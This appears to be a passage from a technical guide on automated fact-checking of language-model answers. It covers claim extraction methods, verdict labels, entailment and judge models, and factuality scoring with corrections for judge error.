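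2. *Selection.* A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It either discards the sentence, returns it unchanged, or rewrites it without the uncheckable parts. The model does this three times, and the sentence goes forward only if at least two of the runs find checkable content.
3. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer from the question and context. Again, two of three runs must succeed.
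4. *Decomposition.* The model splits the clarified sentence into claims that can stand alone. It puts inferred details in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", which shows the checker which words the sentence didn't contain.

Disambiguation is the most unusual stage, because earlier methods either ignored ambiguity or assumed that the model could always resolve it. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context is that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, but if the context is that both are environmental pioneers, readers can't tell which meaning is intended.

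When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This prevents a verdict on a claim the answer may not contain, but it also leaves clear claims unchecked. The final report should therefore mark the sentence as ambiguous and give both readings if possible. If both are true, the ambiguity does little harm.

The fixed window of context can cause mistakes in long lists. The item "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a description of what a company did, depending on the list's introduction, which could be more than five sentences back. Repeating the introduction for each item when removing the formatting avoids this problem.

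### The test on Copilot answers

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, covering many topics. Three people labeled whether each of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, with at least two judging each sentence. About 63% of the sentences did. Agreement was poor at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.72 after two practice rounds, so even trained people don't always agree on what is checkable.

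They compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, a method that splits sentences and adds context in a single step. GPT-4o did the extraction for all four. The comparison covered three properties:

- *Entailment*: if the original text is true, the extracted claim must be true as well.
- *Coverage*: the claims should include all the checkable content and leave out the rest.
- *Decontextualization*: the claim should carry enough context to get the right verdict on its own.

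| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Sentences correctly classified | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Passed the context test (Google / Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% / 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 79.0% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% / 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 65.0% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% / 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 63.7% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% / 78.6% |

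Labeling every sentence as containing a factual claim would be correct for 63% of sentences, and DnD and SAFE do barely better. Neither includes instructions for sentences without factual claims. VeriScore rarely extracts opinions, but it misses almost half of the checkable details, so a wrong figure among them would never be checked. Claimify's main advantage is that it avoids both extracting non-factual content and missing checkable details. Its lead on context is only one to two percentage points, and with Bing the difference from VeriScore was not statistically significant.

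These results come from the people who designed both Claimify and the test, and GPT-4o did most of the grading as well as the extraction. In spot checks, they disagreed with GPT-4o's entailment verdict on only 5 of 80 claims and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed. But the figures for details exclude the 19% of sentences where the model and the human labelers disagreed about whether there was anything to check. Those are probably the hardest sentences, so coverage in practice may be lower.

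### Comparing a claim with its fullest version

The context test addresses missing context, which is hard to notice from the claim alone. Suppose an answer says that on the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast about electric vehicles, Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor produces "John Smith supports government regulations." The claim has a full name and no pronouns, so it seems complete. A search might then find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would mark the claim false even though the original sentence was true.

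Other claims seem incomplete but can still be checked. Another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples is the claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits the description.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore measure whether the missing context changes the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of the claim, with all the relevant context. For Smith, that version includes the podcast, the episode and its subject. The system searches separately for evidence on the short and full versions and judges each against its own evidence. If the short claim is supported, the system also checks whether the same evidence supports the full version. The possible results, with Claimify's figures for Google Search, are:

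| Short claim | Full version | Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already complete | – | Pass | 16.3% |
| Supported | Supported, including by the short claim's evidence | Pass | 47.6% |
| Supported | Supported, but only by different evidence | Fail | 7.9% |
| Supported | Supported only by the short claim's evidence | Pass | 5.8% |
| Supported | Not supported by either set of evidence | Fail | 6.5% |
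| Not supported | Supported | Fail | 5.0% |
| Not supported | Not supported | Pass | 10.8% |

In the third row, the verdict is right but the reason is wrong. "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A checker might find a John Miller who designs buildings and count the claim as supported. In the fourth row, the short claim is better because the extra words led the search away from useful evidence.

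The short and full versions receive different verdicts in the fifth and sixth rows, which together make up 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's, 12.5% of SAFE's and 13.0% of DnD's. Some of these verdicts may differ because the search engine returned different pages, not because context was missing. The test also counts the last row as a pass, even when both searches failed to find the right document. It is therefore better for comparing extractors than for estimating how often a verdict is wrong.

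### When added context changes the claim

Adding context can solve the John Smith problem, but it also puts back the details that splitting removed. *DNDSCORE* (2024), by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, who developed the DnD method, shows this with a chatbot's biography of Quentin Tarantino. It calls Tarantino, who was born in 1963, "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema".

Splitting the sentence about Quentin Tarantino without adding context gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false. If the extractor then adds context to each claim, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" and the third gains the wrong decade too, so all three are false. Adding context before splitting gives four claims, including "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", which repeats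 a fact from an earlier sentence. Three of the four are true. The share of true claims is therefore 67%, 0% or 75%, depending on whether and when the extractor adds context.

The choice also matters for whole collections of text. Wanner and colleagues scored biographies by 12 language models. The average share of supported claims was 33% when they only split the text into claims and 46% when they then added context to the claims. Adding context can raise the score because a judge will often reject a claim about "he" when it's unclear who that is.

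Their solution is to give the judge both versions and ask it to verify only the small claim, using the longer one as background. The judge can then identify "he" as Tarantino without rechecking whether he worked in the 1930s. The average score under this method ranged from 42% to 62%, depending on how they produced the claims and context, so two factuality scores are comparable only if they come from the same extraction method. The figures don't show which version is the most accurate, because a higher score isn't necessarily better.

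*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a main fact and its qualifiers together but judges each separately. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the main fact is the population, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the date is wrong, two of the three parts are still supported. Averaged over five models, TriQua's scores for 157 biographies differed from human scores by about 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, and VeriScore's differed by 0.088.

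That is a small improvement, but a verdict that shows which part is wrong helps someone correct the text. Partial credit is less useful for deciding whether the reader can rely on the sentence. If Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12% in 2024 and the answer gives the year as 2025, the claim is false even if its other parts are right.

### Lost conditions and connections

Splitting can also remove a condition that limits a claim. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about gold. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the condition that demand for gold jewelry disappeared, which turned a hypothetical into a forecast.

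Four people examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers and found about 13% incomplete. Half of these lacked a condition, 38% had an ambiguous reference, and 6% made a comparison without saying what they were comparing. The extracted facts also missed an average of 1.2 connections of time or cause per answer. If an answer says that one event caused another and the extractor keeps only the two events, the checker can mark both as supported even if the causal link is wrong.

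VeriFact adds a repair step in which three language models check for incomplete facts and missing connections. If any of them flags a problem, a model rewrites the fact or adds a new one. Agreement between a single model and the human annotators was fairly low. Together, the three models caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing connections, but they also raised more false alarms.

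In a second set of answers, people completed the facts by hand, and the verdict changed for 24.9% of the revised facts. Supported facts fell sharply and contradicted facts rose, so dropping context had made the answers look more accurate than they were. The researchers chose answers in which SAFE often had these problems, so incomplete facts are less common in ordinary text, but completing one may still have a similar effect.

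### Copying errors faithfully

An extractor must reproduce the answer's mistakes. Suppose the answer says that Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12%, but the language model extracting the claims has seen the accounts and writes 2%. The judge compares 2% with the accounts and returns "supported", even though the answer is wrong. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes the same danger with a text about the actor Lanny Flaherty. Correcting a wrong birth date during extraction would raise the text's factuality score, although the text would still contain the error.

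This risk probably grows as models become more knowledgeable, because a model that knows the right figure is more likely to write it. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) instruct their extractor to copy claims verbatim. But a claim like "It rose 12%" can't be checked without adding a company and a year. A workable rule is that the extractor may add words only from the question or the rest of the answer, in brackets, and may not change any name, date, number or negation. If the answer contradicts itself, the extractor should keep both versions.

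An entailment check can catch silent corrections, because a sentence about 12% doesn't entail a claim about 2%. The judge for this check should have only the answer and the extracted claim. If it also has the accounts, it may accept the corrected figure because that figure is true. For numbers and dates, a simple program that compares the two texts is more reliable.

### What extraction errors do to the verdict

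Suppose an answer includes the sentence "If wheat prices stay low, Harrow Mills expects flour revenue to rise 8% in 2026," and the company's report contains the same statement. The correct verdict is "supported." The table shows how different errors in extracting the claim could change that verdict.

| What the extractor does | Effect on the check |
|---|---|
| Writes "Flour revenue will rise 8% in 2026" | The claim about the company's expectations becomes a forecast, so the verdict is insufficient evidence. |
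| Writes "It expects revenue to rise 8%" | The search may find another company or year, and the verdict could be anything. |
| Drops "If wheat prices stay low" | A strict judge rejects the claim. A lenient one accepts it, and the reader sees a firmer forecast than the company made. |
| Adds "after a fall in 2025" from a mistaken sentence elsewhere in the answer | The judge refutes the claim because of a detail that this sentence didn't contain. |
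| Also extracts "Harrow Mills sells flour" and "2026 is a year" | The verdict on the forecast stays the same, but the overall score rises. |
| Discards the sentence as speculation | The sentence gets no verdict, so an error in it would go unnoticed. |

Wrongly marking a claim "refuted" is the easiest of these errors to discover, because somebody will usually check the claim again before changing the text. Claims that are wrongly marked "supported" or missed altogether are more dangerous, because the reader has no reason to look at them.

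### Training the extractor

Most extractors are general-purpose models following written instructions. In several 2026 projects, researchers instead trained small models for the task, rewarding them when their claims led to correct verdicts. Magomere and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 13,700 examples from a much larger model. Before writing the claims, the model had to find the checkable part of a sentence, add context, and identify relations such as cause or negation. A second round rewarded correct formatting, accurate verdicts, and claims that met a quality checklist.

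The small trained model reached a macro-F1 of 71.8 over six test settings, slightly above the 71.1 of a model about 50 times larger that followed the same instructions without the training. But on one of the six, a set of ChatGPT answers to general knowledge questions, the small model's score fell from 68.6 to 67.2 after training.

Without the checklist, when the model was rewarded only for correct formatting and accurate verdicts, it wrote fewer, broader claims, and its score on the general knowledge questions fell to 64.9. An earlier system, which used the judge's confidence to learn when to split text, also produced few claims, only 1.7 per text. On long Copilot answers, it recognized 94% of the supported texts but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A broad claim that is mostly right tends to bring up evidence for the right parts, so the error is easy to miss.

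Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a model to turn a claim into questions and answer them from a document. To test whether a question was useful, they removed its answer and had a judge model reach a verdict from the others. A question scored +1 if the verdict was right only with its answer, +½ if it was right with or without it, 0 if it was wrong with or without it, and −1 if it was right only without it. The whole set received the lowest score of any question in it, so good questions couldn't make up for a misleading one. They chose this method after a judge model, asked directly to rate each question's relevance, gave nearly all of them about 0.9.

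Their 7-billion-parameter model matched systems up to four times its size. But the reward is for reaching the right verdict, which makes it less useful for training a system to find every mistake in a text that needs correcting. If a claim contains two errors, either one is enough to refute it, so questions about both receive only half a point.

### When splitting helps

Splitting claims doesn't always improve the verdict. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that splitting improved fact-checking in some studies and worsened it in others. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts each and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some judge models performed best on claims with more than one fact.

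Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found a similar result with newer models when they tested short claims with the evidence already supplied. Judging the whole claim at once had an F1 score of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. With a smaller model, its lead over TriQua grew to four points. One reason is that when a claim is split into parts, mistakenly rejecting one part is enough to reject the whole claim.

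When a claim is split into parts, it seems to matter a great deal whether each part has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that settled each one. Splitting improved the verdicts when every small claim came with its own passages. When the model received the same full set of articles for every small claim, splitting did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse. Wrong labels on the small claims also carried over into the final verdict, but an incorrect "true" or "false" did more damage than an "unverified".

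Whether to split a text before checking it therefore depends on its length and sources. The checker can judge a short sentence whole if it comes from one known document. A paragraph that combines figures from the annual report, a news story and an analyst's forecast needs splitting, because no single search is likely to find evidence for all of it. After judging the parts, the checker should reread the original sentence against the combined evidence. This can reveal an unsupported causal claim, such as when the evidence shows that Harrow Mills' revenue and wheat prices both rose but not that one caused the other.

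## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

To reach a verdict on an extracted claim, a checker writes search queries, retrieves passages, compares them with the claim, and chooses a label. A failure at any step can produce the wrong label, and readers can't tell from the label alone which step failed. "Insufficient evidence", for example, may mean that no evidence exists or that the search missed it.

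### From query to verdict

The simplest way to search the web for evidence is to use the claim itself as the query, as the system in *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does. But a search for "Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12%" may favor pages that repeat the figure over the accounts that would correct it, so it is safer to add a neutral query such as "Harrow Mills revenue 2025". In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used only neutral queries. They had language models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then searched for evidence using only each article's subject, so that the article's wording couldn't influence the results.

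The system then ranks the passages it has found. Lexical search counts shared words, while semantic search compares meanings and can match "turnover" with "revenue". Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combined the two:

relevance = α × semantic score + (1 − α) × lexical score

On 166 scientific claims, α = 0.9 worked best, but only slightly better than semantic search alone. The top-ranked sentence contained evidence for 56% of the claims, and the top five included at least one evidence sentence for 94%. A judge that saw only the top result would have had no evidence for the other 44%. The task was easy because the system was given the right document to search.

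Many systems give the judge only the short preview that a search engine shows under each link. In Wan and colleagues' data, these previews averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,050. A preview often ends before the relevant figure, so the judge labels the evidence insufficient even though the full page would have settled the claim. Wan and colleagues' system downloads the pages and gives the judge the most relevant parts.

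Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues told their judge models to use only the supplied evidence and to pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately".

### What each verdict means

Evidence supports a claim if it shows that every part of the claim is true, and refutes the claim if it shows that any part is false. Evidence that does neither is insufficient. The table applies these definitions to the claim that Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12% from 2024 to 2025.

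| Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Accounts showing revenue of £50 million in 2024 and £56 million in 2025 | Supported |
| Accounts showing £50 million in 2024 and £51 million in 2025 | Refuted |
| An article about the company's new mill, with no revenue figures | Insufficient evidence |
| A company statement that revenue "rose in 2025", with no figure | Insufficient evidence, with partial support |
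| Two equally reliable reports for the same period, one giving 12% and the other 9% | Insufficient evidence, because the sources conflict |

A claim is partially supported when the evidence establishes some of it and leaves the rest open. Min and colleagues avoided this label because people often disagree about when it applies, and split sentences into smaller claims instead. That works for most sentences, but a claim like "rose 12%" is hard to split further. If the evidence confirms a rise but not its size, saying so is more useful to the reader than the label "partially supported".

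Checkers should also record conflicting evidence separately from missing evidence, because conflicts require someone to compare the sources, while missing evidence requires another search. Wan and colleagues criticize VeriScore for labeling both "inconclusive". Their own system separates them and adds a label for claims that nobody could verify. That label means the extraction step let through an opinion or an ambiguous statement.

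### Why silence is not refutation

The search-based chatbot PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Julia Faye's notable films included *Cleopatra* (1934). Min and colleagues found that neither Wikipedia's page on Faye nor its page on the film mentioned the other. Their method has only two labels, so the claim counted as "not supported". With three labels, the verdict would be "insufficient evidence", because a page about an actor can easily leave out a film.

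An omission counts against a claim only when the source would have included the fact if it were true. If Harrow Mills's annual report doesn't mention a donation to a flood appeal, that doesn't refute the claim that the company made one. But if the report has a complete list of the company's subsidiaries and none of them is Polish, it does refute the claim that Harrow Mills owns a Polish subsidiary.

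A model's measured accuracy can change greatly depending on how claims without sufficient evidence are counted. In GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski found that 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% lacked sufficient evidence. Precision is roughly 98% if the last group is excluded and 68% if it is counted as failure. A report should state both figures, because the first does not show how many claims remain unverified and the second can make those claims look like errors.

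"Refuted" also seems to be the least reliable label. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of the judge model's verdicts, 33 for each label. The person labeled 37 claims as supported, 38 as lacking evidence and 24 as refuted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations were wrong.

### Entailment models and judge models

An entailment model is a small model trained to classify pairs of texts. Given a passage and a claim, it returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (called "neutral"). The three probabilities add up to 1. A general judge model is much larger, follows written instructions and can read several passages together.

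HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, uses an entailment model with 435 million parameters. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages of different lengths, and compares the claim with every one:

score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

The two probabilities can come from different passages. If they are 0.92 and 0.05, the score is 0.87 and the claim is well supported. If they are 0.30 and 0.95, the score is −0.65 and the source contradicts the claim. When the source does not address the claim, both probabilities are low and the score is close to zero.

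Oukelmoun and colleagues tested how well HallDetect and several judge models could spot news summaries that were unfaithful to their source. The judges had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were compressed to run on a home computer. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.1 to 0.59 for Gemma 2, while HallDetect scored between 0.73 and 0.77. HallDetect caught at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries, but around four in ten of its warnings were false alarms, partly because it flags a whole summary if one claim is contradicted. On summaries of conversations, almost four in five warnings were false. The judges date from 2024 and none was large, so the test shows only that a small specialized detector can beat compressed general-purpose models.

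### The test on scientific claims

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues got the opposite result. They gave an entailment model and three judge models the same five sentences for each of 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Macro-F1 gives the three verdicts equal weight, and the last three columns show how many claims of each kind the model labeled correctly.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient evidence |
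|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 74% | 39% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 82% | 27% | 80% |
| Entailment model | 0.32 | 68% | 89% | 5% |

Much of the entailment model's failure came from the rule that turned its probabilities into a verdict. The rule ignored the neutral probability and compared only entailment with contradiction. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but 55% of the remaining 3% favored entailment. That was above the 52% threshold, so the system answered "supported". The researchers had chosen the rule and the threshold using only supported and refuted claims, so they could not have found the problem with that data.

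The entailment model also evaluated each sentence separately. If one sentence gives Harrow Mills' revenue for 2024 and another gives it for 2025, neither alone entails that revenue rose 12%. A judge model can combine them, but it may get the arithmetic wrong.

Some of the claims came from the SciFact collection. The researchers left out SciFact claims with no listed evidence, so the remaining ones were all either supported or refuted. On these, the entailment model was 74% accurate, within the judges' range of 70% to 78%. All the "insufficient evidence" cases came from a second collection, so it is hard to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the subject matter.

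The judges differed most in how they handled refuted claims. Mistral labeled 57 of the 152 refuted claims "supported", Llama labeled 32, and Qwen3 labeled only 2. Labeling a refuted claim "supported" is the most harmful mistake for a fact-checker, because it makes a false claim look as if it passed a check.

The researchers also tried accepting a verdict only when the entailment model and a judge agreed, and otherwise answering "insufficient evidence". This lowered macro-F1 for all three judges. With Qwen3 as the judge, the rule fixed 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Still, when Qwen3 and the entailment model agreed, 91% of their verdicts were correct, so disagreement is better used to decide which claims a person should read.

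### Larger models and more roles on the same evidence

When a judge isn't accurate enough, the obvious remedies are to use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several models. In November 2026, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues compared all three in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, every system received the same mix of the fact-checkers' evidence and material written for other claims, and none could search for more.

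The multi-role system, called the Tribunal, uses two separate model calls to propose quotations for or against the claim. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passages. An auditor model then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side proposed it. A program derives the verdict from the quotations that pass, and the Tribunal abstains if none pass.

| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Decided claims | Decisions that were correct |
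|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal with Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

A claim counts as decided if the system answered anything other than "insufficient evidence". The larger Qwen model decided far fewer claims than the smaller one, but was right more often on those it decided. One claim said that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name anyone. The 9B model accepted the claim, while the 27B model and Gemma answered "insufficient evidence" because the names were missing. The fact-checkers had labeled the claim "supported", so the stricter answer counted as an error, even though the instructions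 required evidence for the whole claim.

The result shows that changing the model can change the standard of proof, so anyone replacing a judge model should test the new one on claims with known verdicts. It doesn't show that larger models are worse at assessing evidence, partly because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions using the 9B model, compressed all the models and switched off their step-by-step reasoning.

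Running the 9B model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, added ten correct verdicts and took about five times the computation. Letting the Tribunal overrule the single judge whenever it reached a verdict added nine, with similar computation. Both gains are small, given that going from one run to five changed whether the verdict was correct for 8% of the claims.

The Tribunal's own rules caused some of its abstentions. Three passages put tourism's share of Kenya's economy at between 8.2% and 10.9%, which refutes a claim of 24%. But all six versions of the Tribunal abstained because the claim didn't state a time period, which one rule required. The Tribunal's verdicts depended mostly on the auditor. Versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the quotations.

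A second model from another company is not necessarily an independent check either. The larger Qwen model and Gemma gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong.

### When a judge's memory overrides the passages

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the test without the fact-checkers' evidence, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers' labels. Some of the remaining passages may have been relevant by chance, but a judge can also answer from what it learned in training.

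In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true, without giving them any evidence. They treated a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. They then supplied evidence and asked again.

Accurate evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of the models' confident errors, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 67% of the errors they were unsure about. When Sun and colleagues altered the evidence to make it false, the models abandoned 28% to 70% of the correct answers they had been confident about. These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and within the Llama 3 family the largest version handled conflicts best, so current judges may do better.

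Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a correct belief despite false evidence. That standard works for judging whether a claim is true, but not for judging whether the evidence supports it. If the only document supplied is a newspaper that misprints Harrow Mills' 12% growth as 2%, the document refutes the claim of 12%, and a judge that answers "supported" from memory is wrong. The checker can deal with the misprint separately by finding a better source.

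Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't a failure to understand instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to mark against. The judges marked unreliably when the new reference contradicted what they had learned in training, but almost as reliably as usual when it matched. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the evidence for a claim step by step. The verdict should have changed to "insufficient evidence", but Llama 3.1 8B often kept its original verdict.

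The same method works as a routine test. The checker runs the judge twice more, once without the decisive passage and once with the key figure changed. If the verdict stays the same both times, it probably didn't depend on the passage.

Some systems use the judge's memory on purpose to save money. FaStfact skips the search when the model gives a definite label with a probability above a set threshold. Partly for this reason, it used about 5,600 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. But a claim that passes this way has no evidence supporting it, so a report should mark it as unchecked against sources. The judge's memory can also be badly wrong. In 2023, ChatGPT judged claims from biographies written by InstructGPT. It accepted 82% from memory and 48% when given passages from Wikipedia, while Min and colleagues' human checkers found support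 for 42.5%.

### Turning verdicts into a score

FActScore is the average precision of a model's answers, leaving out requests the model declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023 and declined 14% of the requests. Because declining doesn't lower the score, Min and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model abstains and how many claims it makes.

SAFE added recall, using the formula that VeriScore later adopted. *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. For an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and *K* = 64:

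precision = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

recall = 40 ÷ 64 = 0.625

F1 at *K* = 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 ÷ (0.80 + 0.625) ≈ 0.70

The score depends heavily on *K*. The same answer scores 0.89 with *K* = 40 and 0.45 with *K* = 128. Researchers usually set *K* from the claims their own extractor finds, so changing the extractor changes the score. A single *K* also can't suit both simple and complicated questions.

Trivial claims can also inflate these scores. Suppose we add 30 statements like "Harrow Mills is a company" to the answer above. It now has 70 supported and 10 unsupported claims, so precision rises to 0.875, recall reaches its maximum of 1, and F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.93. The answer still contains the same 10 unsupported claims, and the reader has more text to read.

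### What FaStfact and FactRBench change

Wan and colleagues replaced the fixed *K* with *K′*, the number of claims that people say an extractor should find in that particular answer. Their recall formula penalizes a count of supported claims, *S*, that is either too low or too high:

recall = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ × |*S* − *K′*|))

The constant γ sets the size of the penalty. If *S* equals *K′*, recall is 1. With γ = 0.05 and *K′* = 64, recall is 0.46 whether the system counts 40 supported claims or 88.

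This stops an extractor from raising the score by listing the same fact several times. It doesn't stop a model from padding its answer with different trivial facts, because *K′* rises along with them. It also doesn't measure what the answer leaves out, so an answer with one safe claim has *K′* = 1 and gets a perfect score, which recall was supposed to prevent.

On 400 answers checked by people, the correct average score by this formula was 0.79. FaStfact gave 0.78, VeriScore 0.90 and SAFE 0.96. But FaStfact's average includes larger errors that cancel out. It scored biographies too high (0.68 instead of 0.52) and another set of long answers too low (0.77 instead of 0.89).

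FactRBench, a test that Liu and colleagues published with VeriFact, measures omissions more directly. Each of its 1,096 questions comes with a list of reference facts, and recall is the share of those facts that the answer includes. In one example, the question was why English wasn't the official language of the United States, given that official documents use it. Llama 3.1 70B correctly replied that the country had no official language at the federal level but gave no reason. The answer's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

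For 649 questions, the lists come from supported claims in the answers of four language models, which favors those models when they are tested. For the other 447, the lists come from popular answers on Reddit. GPT-4o, one of the four models, had a recall of 77% on the first group and 17% on the second. Human answers contain many details that a good reply could leave out, so the 17% doesn't mean that GPT-4o missed most of what mattered.

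### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Even with a good formula, a score reflects the judge's mistakes. Two rates describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge labels "supported", and specificity is the share of other claims that it doesn't. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and the evidence supports 800 of 1,000 claims.

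| | Judge answers "supported" | Judge gives another verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the claim | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Evidence doesn't support it | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a support rate of 76%, although the true rate is 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

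Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to judge models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 ÷ 0.70 = 0.80.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. In the table, 40 of the 760 "supported" verdicts are still wrong, and so are a third of the other verdicts. The correction therefore doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular sentence about Harrow Mills.

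The two rates have to come from claims that people have labeled, and small errors in them matter. If the sensitivity were 0.85, the same observed rate of 76% would imply a true rate of 86%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points.

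*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs, and included the uncertainty in both rates in their margins of error. They had to assume that the model was equally accurate throughout the full set.

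That assumption is riskier when the same judge checks another model's answers. If the judge's rates stay fixed, any overestimate should shrink as the true support rate rises. In Min and colleagues' 2023 data, the true rate was lowest for InstructGPT, higher for ChatGPT and highest for PerplexityAI, but ChatGPT as the judge overestimated it by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points respectively. Chance could explain the difference between the first two figures, but labeling a new sample for each model is safer.

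An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the labeled sample)

Suppose people find that 78% of the claims in a sample are supported, while the judge rates 74% of that sample and 76% of the full set as supported. The estimate is 78 + λ(76 − 74), which is 80% when λ = 1. Choosing the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible gives little weight to a judge that adds little information.

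### What a "supported" verdict leaves open

A "supported" verdict doesn't mean the source is right, and finding more sources doesn't always help. If ten websites copy a newspaper's misprint, a search will find eleven pages that support the wrong figure, but they are only one piece of evidence. A company's own accounts may also be out of date if the company has since corrected them. A verdict should therefore always include the name and date of its source.

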